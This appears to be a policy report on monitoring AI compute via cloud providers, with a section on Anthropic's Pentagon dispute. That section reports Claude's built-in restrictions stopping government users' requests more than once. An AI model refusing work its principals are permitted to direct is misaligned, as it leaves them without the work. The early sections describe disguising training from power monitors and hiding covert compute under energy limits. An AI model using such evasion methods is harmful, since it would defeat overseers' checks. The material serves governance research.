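An inspector may not be able to anticipate every way to disguise a workload, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. In a day of testing on one chip, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 20,000 chips produced false alarms that often, an inspector would receive about 2,300 an hour. A practical system would have to combine signals from many chips before alerting anyone.

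The monitor also depends on the operator recording the permitted work honestly. Leaving something out by mistake causes constant alarms, but if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

Sensors on every chip would be expensive, so a regulator might prefer one meter for a whole building. Large training runs alternate between heavy computing and lighter communication about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Over a full day, it detected at least 87 percent of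 runs that used the most effective disguise they found.

In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to get the same result. If the same were true of the $139 million run, hiding it would cost an extra $129 million to $371 million. But all the study's power readings came from simulations, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. An alarm would justify an inspection but would not prove that anyone had trained a model.

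Electricity use is a poor guide to how much computing took place, because the energy an operation needs varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and found that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's declared capacity without raising total energy use above a plausible level. The strictest additional checks, such as running the declared work again, reduced the upper limit on hidden work to 5.9 percent. Even 5.9 percent is a lot in a large data centre. If 100,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second for a year, it would be almost 2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice as many as in the example run.

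These measurements can still compromise privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and parameters and to reconstruct users' text. A regulator that collected very detailed readings could learn much more than whether a customer was training a model. Keeping only the classifier's result and deleting the readings would be safer.

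### Confidential computing and attestation

None of these methods can show which data a developer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test. Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove both without giving its model to anyone.

The hardware keeps the customer's code and data encrypted in memory, so the provider cannot read them even while the chip is working on them. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software it is running. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it accepts only basic software with a valid signature. It then produces an attestation of what it has loaded. The overseer checks the attestation's signature and compares the loaded software with software it has already approved.

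For instance, a regulator and a developer could agree on a program that runs a safety test and outputs only the score. With an attestation, the regulator would know that the score came from the agreed program without seeing the model's parameters. The regulator would still have to decide whether the test was any good.

The overseer no longer has to take the provider's word for what ran, but it must trust the chip's manufacturer to have protected the keys and designed the hardware well. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, Intel's system for protecting software in this way. The provider also has physical access to the machines, which would matter if the provider were under investigation.

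Scale has been another limitation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as of April 2026 Nvidia's existing system did not support work spread over several AI chips. Nvidia now advertises confidential computing across a whole rack of its Vera Rubin system, which holds 72 AI chips. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting it. A run on 20,000 chips would fill about 278 such racks, and a regulator would need to confirm that every rack was running the approved software and that their reports belonged to the same job.

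An attestation also covers only the machines that produce one. A developer could prove that a thousand chips ran approved software while another thousand did something else, so the regulator also needs a complete list of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves a cluster to prove that no undeclared work took place. This method would not rely on a processor that both sides trust. It would not establish whether the declared work was allowed.

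Meters inside the chips could count operations directly and resist tampering, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Regulators who want to act before 2030 will probably have to rely on billing records, classification and inspections.

### Why misuse of a running model is harder to see

A harmful request leaves almost no trace in a provider's operating records because answering it takes so little computation. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, and running it takes about two. A model with 100 billion parameters would use about 10¹⁵ operations to write a 5,000-token answer, which would take one chip two and a half seconds at the speed assumed earlier. The example training run uses 100 billion times as many operations.

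A provider can learn little about misuse from chip activity, because a request for help with a weapon and a request for a recipe use the chip in much the same way. Detecting misuse requires reading the requests or scanning them with software. AWS can do this on Bedrock, its managed service. A provider of raw machines usually cannot, and Microsoft could not see the content when it looked into the Israeli military's use of its cloud. Confidential computing would make misuse even harder to detect, unless the customer ran a misuse filter inside the protected area and used attestation to prove the filter was running.

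*Beyond Training* examined 20 ways to oversee models in use and found that 15 relied on technology that major providers already had in production. But that finding applies when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that ran the model itself. Customer checks are also harder to apply than for training, because requests arrive in huge numbers and often from other software, whereas a training customer signs one large contract. Monitoring each request intrudes on users' privacy in a way that measuring a training run does not.

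Operating records can show the scale of a deployment. From the amount of compute a customer uses, a provider can estimate how many copies of a model the customer is running or how fast they work. This could help a regulator check whether a banned service was still operating on a large scale, but not find one person who needed a single dangerous answer.

The total compute used in training has become a weaker sign of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a later model trained to reason at length. o1's additional reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of the compute used in GPT-4o's initial training, yet o1 did substantially better on difficult science and mathematics questions. In the example above, a tenth of the compute would cost about $14 million, and a provider looking only for 10²⁶ operations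 would miss it.

Models can gain abilities after training. Goemans and colleagues cite a version of Qwen3 with only four billion parameters that performed as well as larger reasoning models when researchers gave it more compute at run time. No threshold on training would have singled out that model.

### What open-weight models change

By the time anyone can download an open-weight model, its large training run is already over, and that run may have taken place in another country or on the developer's own machines. A person who wants to misuse the model can rent a few chips, and the provider will see a small, ordinary account.

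The developer of an open-weight model cannot help much either, because it has no control over copies on other people's machines. Anthropic, by contrast, can require AWS to keep and review what people type into Claude Fable 5. Users can also remove an open-weight model's built-in refusals by training it a little further. The cloud provider can close an account once it learns of misuse, perhaps from a victim or the police. If the model is small enough, people can run it on a home computer without a cloud provider.

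Cloud records remain useful when someone needs to run many copies of a model at once. A customer running an open-weight model as 1,000 autonomous agents, each on its own chip, would pay $48,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. A provider would know about an account that large and could ask who owned it and what it was for. But it would have trouble telling from the bill and the chips' activity alone whether the customer was running a fraud operation or answering its own customers' emails.

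## Who prevailed when contracts, governments and providers disagreed

A provider whose records give it reason to suspect a customer still needs the right to act on that suspicion. Three recent disputes concerned who had that right. In 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's cloud service. Google and Amazon had reportedly given up the power to do the same in their own contract with Israel. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon barred Claude from defence work.

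The customers were all national-security agencies, and none of the disputes began with a rule about AI safety. But each dispute forced someone to choose between a principle and a valuable customer, a choice companies seldom face when they make public statements about regulation.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The investigation, conducted with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

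According to the reporters, the project to store intercepted calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud took shape in late 2021, when Yossi Sariel, the commander of the Israeli military's Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure had room for the calls of millions of people. Engineers from both organisations then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

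Microsoft disputed much of this. A spokesperson said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its services. One intelligence source doubted that the company's local executives were unaware of it, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The Israeli military said it acted within international law. In a second statement, it denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its own accounts.

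In an earlier investigation of its Israeli business, Microsoft (2025) interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, and announced in May that it had found "no evidence" that Azure or its AI products had harmed people in Gaza. Microsoft said in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what happened in the government cloud that other companies ran for Israel's defence ministry. The finding therefore depended on what Microsoft's employees knew and were willing to say.

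After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled a set of services for a unit in the Israeli defence ministry. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* explains that the reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. These records showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. Smith also thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from collecting.

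Billing records could confirm the story, but they would probably never have revealed it, because a large storage bill in the Netherlands looks much the same whether the customer is keeping phone calls or backup copies of its payroll. The bill became evidence once insiders had told reporters what the data was. Microsoft could then enforce its terms without reading anybody's files, so customer privacy did not prevent it from acting, but it depended on a leak to learn what the customer was storing.

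Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept the rest of the relationship. According to its June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft still sells the ministry software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation, and helps protect Israeli networks against attack. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* notes that the block on Unit 8200 brought no wider sanctions against the military or the ministry.

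Before or soon after disabling the services, Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. The company has not published any answer from the ministry. Covington's factual findings did not change after September. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, closer attention to how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, regular policy reviews, better guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for complaints about how customers use its technology.

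In May 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. The June summary only partly met the first request. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that the summary leaves open what the military stored on Azure and how it used the data.

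The Decoder also notes that the summary omits the departure of Microsoft Israel's head, Alon Haimovich. He left in May 2026 after Microsoft's global management investigated the subsidiary, and several other managers left too. According to Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, the investigation considered whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft has not said so publicly. If Globes is right, headquarters could have unknowingly given wrong information to a regulator that asked about this customer.

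The suspension enforced Microsoft's own rule but may have achieved little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. Smith announced it seven weeks after the Guardian's article, and The Decoder cites later Guardian reporting that the data seemed to have left the Netherlands after the article appeared. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, where Microsoft could not enforce its rule.

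Microsoft gave up some revenue. In 2023 its staff estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to +972 Magazine. A total of $500 million would average $100 million a year, about 1 percent of what OpenAI brought Microsoft in a single quarter of 2026. The larger loss may come later. Globes reports that the ministry intends to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, and that military IT units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

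Smith presented the suspension as Microsoft's own choice, saying, "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer." By that account, Microsoft was not accommodating outside oversight, because it wrote the rule, selected the law firm and decided the penalty. Outsiders still supplied most of the pressure. Employees had interrupted Nadella's speeches, and 60 investors, whose shares were worth only $80 million, had demanded better monitoring of customers.

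European law may also have mattered more than Smith's message suggests. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. The unit went ahead anyway. Microsoft was then serving a highly contentious customer in Europe, under an ordinary commercial contract that let it enforce its terms. Israel had negotiated a very different contract with Microsoft's competitors.

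### What Google and Amazon accepted in Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon jointly won a $1.2 billion contract for Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main public cloud programme. The contract runs for an initial seven years and covers ministries, security agencies and the military. Both companies built data centres in Israel for the programme so that the government's data could stay in the country.

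The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a Google lawyer who warned executives before the bid that the company would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The lawyer added that Israel could change the contract on its own and that Google would have almost no ability to sue over breaches of the rules on permitted use.

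The best public evidence about those rules comes from the Israeli government, which posted a 63-page overview of the contract on its procurement website. Under the contract, "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace the companies' standard terms, and the government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogues. The Finance Ministry confirmed that the adjusted terms exist but called them confidential. Google has told reporters and its employees that Nimbus is subject to its terms of service and acceptable use policy.

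Google's statement may be accurate. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), which draws on two internal Google reports, indicates that the government agreed to follow the acceptable use policy. Before the government agreed, however, Google's staff had rated the risk of a violation as relatively low, because they understood the policy as a rule against things like computer viruses and sexual images, which a government was unlikely to post. Any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would also be resolved in the customer's favor. Google can therefore say that its policy applies and still have very little power to enforce it against a military.

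The companies' right to stop service is even more contentious. In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published a second investigation, based on leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a finalised version of the contract. They reported that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's service, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that cut off or restricted service would face a lawsuit for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties. The main limits on Israel's use are bans on breaking Israeli law, infringing copyright and reselling the technology.

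Israeli officials wanted the clause because they feared that employees or shareholders might push the companies to drop Israel, or that activists might sue in Europe. A Finance Ministry lawyer had already told reporters in 2021 that the tender requirements did not let the companies terminate the service.

The second reported demand concerned the gag orders that can accompany a foreign court's order for data. According to the leaked documents, the company gets around a gag order by making a small payment that tells Israel which country obtained the data. The contract calls this "special compensation". The amount in shekels is the country's international dialling code, with zeros added to make four digits, and the company must pay it within 24 hours.

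| Country that obtains the data | Dialling code | Payment in shekels |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +1 | 1,000 |
| Italy | +39 | 3,900 |
| Ireland | +353 | 3,530 |
| Any country the company may not identify even by this signal | | 100,000 |

Former American prosecutors told the Guardian that such a signal could violate a gag order. Others thought it might satisfy the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Israeli officials also noted that the demand might conflict with American law and force the companies to break either the contract or the law.

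Both companies denied wrongdoing. Amazon said it had no processes for circumventing its confidentiality obligations when it received a binding order. Google called the accusations false, said it would never evade its legal duties, and added that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract", according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*. Israel's Finance Ministry said its suppliers obey the law but declined to discuss the terms. Neither company answered when reporters asked whether it had ever sent the signal.

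These denials do not settle what the companies signed. Amazon described its procedures, but it could have agreed to a clause and never carried it out. Google's point about tender documents is weaker because the reporters say they also had the finalised contract. Google's own staff had made a similar complaint internally. The Intercept quotes the second report's warning that Google had to consult the Israeli authorities before answering law enforcement requests, and sometimes get their approval, which "could cause us to breach international legal orders / law". The evidence that Google accepted tight restrictions on cooperating with foreign investigators is therefore strong. The evidence for the coded payments is weaker because it rests on leaked Israeli documents, and there is no public evidence that either company ever made one.

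Before Google bid, its staff expected "very limited visibility" into how the Israeli government used the service, and they noted that Google could not restrict what ministries and security agencies moved to the cloud. Google would also set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company. Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy Google hired, recommended keeping machine learning tools from the Israeli military, but the military got access to the full range of AI tools. Google had estimated that its Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and private companies.

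In 2025 the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, recommended that shareholders vote against an independent audit of how the company checks whether customers' surveillance and military uses of its technology harm human rights. The board said Alphabet's existing process was enough. But that process depends on information that Google staff did not expect to get from Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government.

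European governments worry that an American provider might cut them off, as happened to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Israel obtained contractual protection against that through Nimbus. The Jerusalem Post describes Nimbus as a contract with "sovereign characteristics", under which the data stays in Israel, arbitrators settle disputes and a company that withdraws pays heavily. The newspaper, which regards the Guardian as hostile to Israel, considers the military negligent for keeping the Unit 8200 recordings abroad under a standard commercial contract that Microsoft could easily end.

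Contract clauses that prevent a provider from dropping a government customer under pressure also prevent it from acting on well-founded complaints about that government. These clauses protect a hospital that needs its records, but also an intelligence unit that collects other people's phone calls.

The companies that gave up the most control seem to have had a competitive advantage. According to the Guardian, Microsoft lost the Nimbus bid partly because it refused some of Israel's terms. If so, Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion contract partly by accepting limits on their own oversight that Microsoft refused, and the intelligence unit that Microsoft later suspended could turn to another provider. Google may also have wanted to stay in Israel because its internal report predicted strong private demand there.

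Amazon has since faced a more specific allegation, that the Israeli military uploaded 3.5 million photographs to its cloud in early 2024 and analysed them with Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition tool. The Guardian reported this on 16 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The leaked documents do not establish that Rekognition decided any particular arrest, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The military declined to comment.

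AWS replied that it had no visibility into customers' workloads. Amazon had given a similar answer to the Nimbus investigation a year earlier. AWS presumably knows roughly how many images a customer submits to Rekognition, because it charges by volume, but it could not identify the people in them from billing data. Microsoft was in a similar position in August 2025 and then searched its own business records. Amazon has announced no comparable review. If the work fell under the Nimbus contract, Amazon could do little about the findings under the contract's reported terms.

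### Anthropic's two refusals

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted limits on its model, Claude, that the government wanted removed. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and the military used Claude on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that the law has not caught up with AI's ability to build a detailed picture of a person's life from data the government can buy. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in either use and that a supplier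 could not decide which lawful missions the military carried out. It regarded the two restrictions as distractions from the real dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

If both sides were telling the truth, they disagreed about authority more than about any planned operation. The Pentagon did not want to ask a company for permission in a crisis, and Anthropic did not want to rely on the government's reading of the law, which can change without the company's consent.

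Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused to give way. Shortly before the deadline expired, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label governments use for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage their systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work that night, so the Pentagon still had access to a leading model.

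Much of the court case concerned what Anthropic could do to a model the military was already using. The Pentagon feared that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. According to Axios, Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model and had no "kill switch" to shut it down. In a sworn statement, an Anthropic executive said the company could update Claude only with the approval of both the government and its cloud provider.

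Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but the arrangement is plausible. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so once the model was on government systems, Anthropic needed other people's help to replace it. The cloud provider probably had more practical control over the running model than Anthropic did, because it operated the machines.

The military had a reasonable answer, however. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivery. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way. A developer without a remote switch can therefore still affect what happens on a classified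 network, because it decides in advance what the model will refuse.

The Pentagon could test each version before using it, as Anthropic pointed out, and keep the old one if the new one was worse. Testing would catch many unwanted refusals, though probably not all. If the Pentagon stopped accepting updates, Anthropic would lose its influence, but the military would be left with an ageing model.

### Two courts, two statutes

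The Pentagon relied on two different laws for its designation, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In early rulings, a judge in California suspended the designation while the case continued, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused to. In practice, Anthropic could not join new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

The California court issued its full ruling on 27 August. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's designation was "unlawful retaliation" for what the company had said about the use of AI (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

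On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case concerning a 2018 supply-chain security law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's presence in its systems as a national-security risk of the kind the law covers. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company favours more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

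The two rulings are legally compatible because each court reviewed the government's use of a different statute, but they are harder to reconcile on the facts. One judge saw a company punished for its opinions, while two others saw a customer rejecting a supplier over the terms of a contract. Until a higher court intervenes, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

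The majority held that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks, and this reasoning could affect oversight of AI in general. On that view, a developer's safety restriction can itself count as a security risk when the customer is the military. The ruling favours whichever administration is in office, so a future one that wanted stricter safeguards could rely on the same deference.

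### How the cloud companies treated Claude

Amazon, Google and Microsoft were not part of the dispute, but all three sell Claude through their clouds and have defence contracts. In his first announcement, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have forced the cloud companies to choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest AI customers.

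The formal designation, issued in early March, was much narrower. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that Claude could stay available to every customer except the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon. Google and Amazon also kept selling Claude for work unrelated to defence. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request that the court halt the designation.

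The providers complied with a public authority and lost some sales, but their response was also the cheapest the law allowed. They withdrew Claude where they had to and kept the far larger commercial business, including Anthropic's spending on their machines. Nothing suggests that they misread the designation, since the courts also treated it as a matter of defence work. A provider following a narrower or broader order on model safety would presumably also consult its lawyers and do no more than they said the order required.

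Microsoft's brief is some evidence that providers will not obey every government order without protest. Microsoft defended Anthropic even though it owns a large stake in Anthropic's competitor OpenAI and sells a great deal of software to the Pentagon. But it also earns money from Anthropic as a cloud customer, and every government supplier would benefit from a ruling that limited such designations. The brief is equally consistent with a principled defence of due process and with commercial self-interest.

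Hegseth's broader threat would have been a much better test. If he had enforced it, each provider would have had to give up either its military contracts or its business with Anthropic, and the public would have learned which mattered more to the provider. The narrower order did not require that choice.

### The three disputes compared

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Project Nimbus | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
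|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could see the use** | The unit. Microsoft saw its own billing and business records but did not open the files | Israeli agencies. Google's staff expected "very limited visibility", and Amazon says it has none into workloads | The Pentagon. Anthropic says it could not see how the military used a deployed model |
| **Who could stop it** | Microsoft, by disabling subscriptions | Israel. Google and Amazon had the technical means but reportedly not the right | The Pentagon, and probably the cloud provider. Anthropic could shape the model before delivery and withhold new versions |
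| **What the contract allowed** | Microsoft's standard terms banned mass surveillance of civilians | Almost any use that is legal in Israel, with no right for the providers to suspend service, according to leaked documents | Most military uses, but not autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted any lawful use |
| **Revenue at stake** | Hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, by Microsoft's estimate | $1.2 billion for the joint contract. Google alone hoped for $3.3 billion from its Israeli data centre over five years | Up to $200 million for Anthropic's contract, plus other defence work. The clouds risked their sales of Claude to defence customers |
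| **Who prevailed** | Microsoft enforced its terms, but the unit reportedly planned to take its data to Amazon | Israel, which has kept its service | The Pentagon on defence work. Anthropic kept its restrictions and its other customers |

The companies' contracts differed more obviously than the revenue at stake. Microsoft could disable a few subscriptions under its standard terms, while Google and Amazon would reportedly have had to break an agreement and pay penalties. Revenue alone does not explain the outcomes, because the contract Microsoft gave up was small for Microsoft, and Nimbus is small for Google and Amazon too. The three companies had settled most of what they could do about Israel's use of the cloud when they negotiated, four years before anyone complained about it.

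Even so, the contract may not have been decisive. Microsoft also faced leaked documents about a specific unit, stored data in European countries with human rights laws, and had employees disrupting its events. Google and Amazon might have kept serving Israel even if their contract had contained Microsoft's terms, and Microsoft might have done nothing if the Guardian's story had been vaguer. Comparing two contracts cannot separate these causes.

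In both the Israeli and American cases, the customer also had alternatives. The Israeli unit that Microsoft suspended could turn to Amazon, and the US military, which rejected Anthropic's terms, could turn to OpenAI. One company's refusal changed who supplied the service and probably caused some delay and expense, but it seems unlikely to have changed what the customer ultimately did with the technology.

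These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often providers yield to customers or governments. They became well known because insiders leaked documents or the parties went to court. If a provider quietly turned away an intelligence agency or accepted a clause like Israel's, reporters would have little to find. Two of the three cases also involve the same government during a war, and armies can demand secrecy and special terms that a start-up could not. None of the customers brought a cloud provider nearly as much revenue as OpenAI or Anthropic does.

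The disputes also provide little evidence of how a provider would respond to a regulator, because none involved an authority with legal power over a cloud company ordering it to make an AI system safer. Microsoft acted under its own terms, Google and Amazon were bound by a customer's terms, and the Pentagon was acting as a buyer when it rejected Anthropic.

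## How regulators with direct authority over cloud firms have fared

Some European regulators already have the legal authority over cloud companies that was missing from those disputes. Financial supervisors monitor the providers because banks rely on their computing services, and competition regulators monitor them because customers find it hard to leave. Neither group has a mandate to make AI safer, and they made their first cloud designations only in November 2025. Even so, these regulators are the closest working example of oversight by a body that a provider cannot dismiss.

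### How the EU supervises the suppliers of its banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is an EU law meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running through cyber attacks and computer failures. It lets supervisors deal directly with the most important technology suppliers, not only with the banks that buy from them.

To identify those suppliers, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, collected the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities then assessed how much the financial system relied on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers that the authorities considered critical could contest the finding.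 The final list, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and, according to PwC Legal, the European subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

A supplier not on the list can apply to join it. Legislators presumably expected some companies to see supervision as a selling point with banks.

Each critical provider answers to one of the three authorities, its lead overseer. Under DORA, the lead overseer can require a provider to hand over contracts, policies, audit reports and incident reports. Its investigators can copy records, summon the provider's representatives and request records of telephone and data traffic. Its inspectors can enter offices and operation centres and seal rooms or files while they work. They normally give reasonable notice, but can arrive unannounced if a warning would make the inspection useless.

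Within three months of an investigation or inspection, the overseer adopts recommendations, which might concern security updates, encryption, or contract terms that could let one failure spread through the financial sector. The overseer can also recommend that a provider not hire a subcontractor outside the EU if the arrangement would seriously threaten financial stability. Under DORA, the overseer can come no closer than this to asking a provider to refuse business, and the company refused would be a supplier rather than a customer.

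DORA does not legally require a provider to follow a recommendation, but a provider that refuses could lose its financial customers. The provider has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it will not. If the overseer finds the explanation inadequate, it says so publicly. National supervisors then make sure that banks take the risk into account, and as a last resort can order them to suspend their use of the service or end the contract.

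A provider that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation first gets at least 30 days to comply. If it still does not, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. The overseer cannot fine a provider for taking no action on a recommendation if the provider reports this.

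Six months of penalties at the maximum rate would cost a provider about 1.8 days of turnover, or half a percent of its annual turnover. It might cost less, because DORA refers to the turnover of the critical provider, and the authorities designated European subsidiaries as the critical providers. If a court read this literally, the ceiling would depend on the turnover of AWS's Luxembourg company rather than Amazon's.

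The overseer's powers are also weaker outside the EU. It can inspect a data centre there only if the inspection is necessary, the inspection concerns services to EU financial firms, the provider consents, and the country's authority does not object. If it cannot inspect the site, it has to rely on the documents it has, and may take the gap into account in its recommendations.

### Britain's shorter list

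Britain has a similar regime but has designated far fewer firms. Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026) reports that the government designated Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July 2026. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them jointly.

The four companies must test whether their services would survive a serious disruption, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. Their supervisors can set resilience standards and require tests of particular scenarios, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026). This authority covers only the services the financial system depends on. Banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers.

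The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which created the regime, lets the British regulators order a provider to do something or to stop doing it. If a provider disobeys, the regulators can publicly censure it and restrict or prohibit its sales to financial firms, but they cannot fine it. The EU's overseers can fine a provider for hiding information, but can only recommend that it change its systems.

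A ban on sales would be a far heavier penalty than a fine, but regulators would find it hard to use. They designated these companies because a sudden loss of service could disrupt many banks at once, and a ban could cause the same disruption. A narrower restriction, such as a ban on new contracts, would be a more believable threat.

### What supervision has produced so far

No inspection report, recommendation or penalty concerning a cloud provider appears to be public under either regime. When the EU authorities published their list in November 2025, ESMA described the examinations as "upcoming". The British regime is less than six months old.

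DORA's disclosure rules offer some clues about this silence. The overseer must publish every penalty unless doing so would seriously endanger financial markets or disproportionately damage the companies involved. It must also disclose any refusal it considers unjustified. The providers have therefore probably not defied it openly, but they may have agreed to difficult changes, or the overseer may not yet have asked for any. The authorities must report every year to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission on how the system is working, and those reports may eventually make this clearer.

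The authorities reported 3,383 major incidents at financial firms in 2025, nearly a third of which began with a failure at a supplier, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* describes direct harm to clients and transactions as generally limited. Most of 2025 had passed before the authorities designated any providers, so these figures are a baseline for later years. Even a large fall in incidents would be hard to attribute to the supervision of cloud providers, because DORA also placed new duties on banks.

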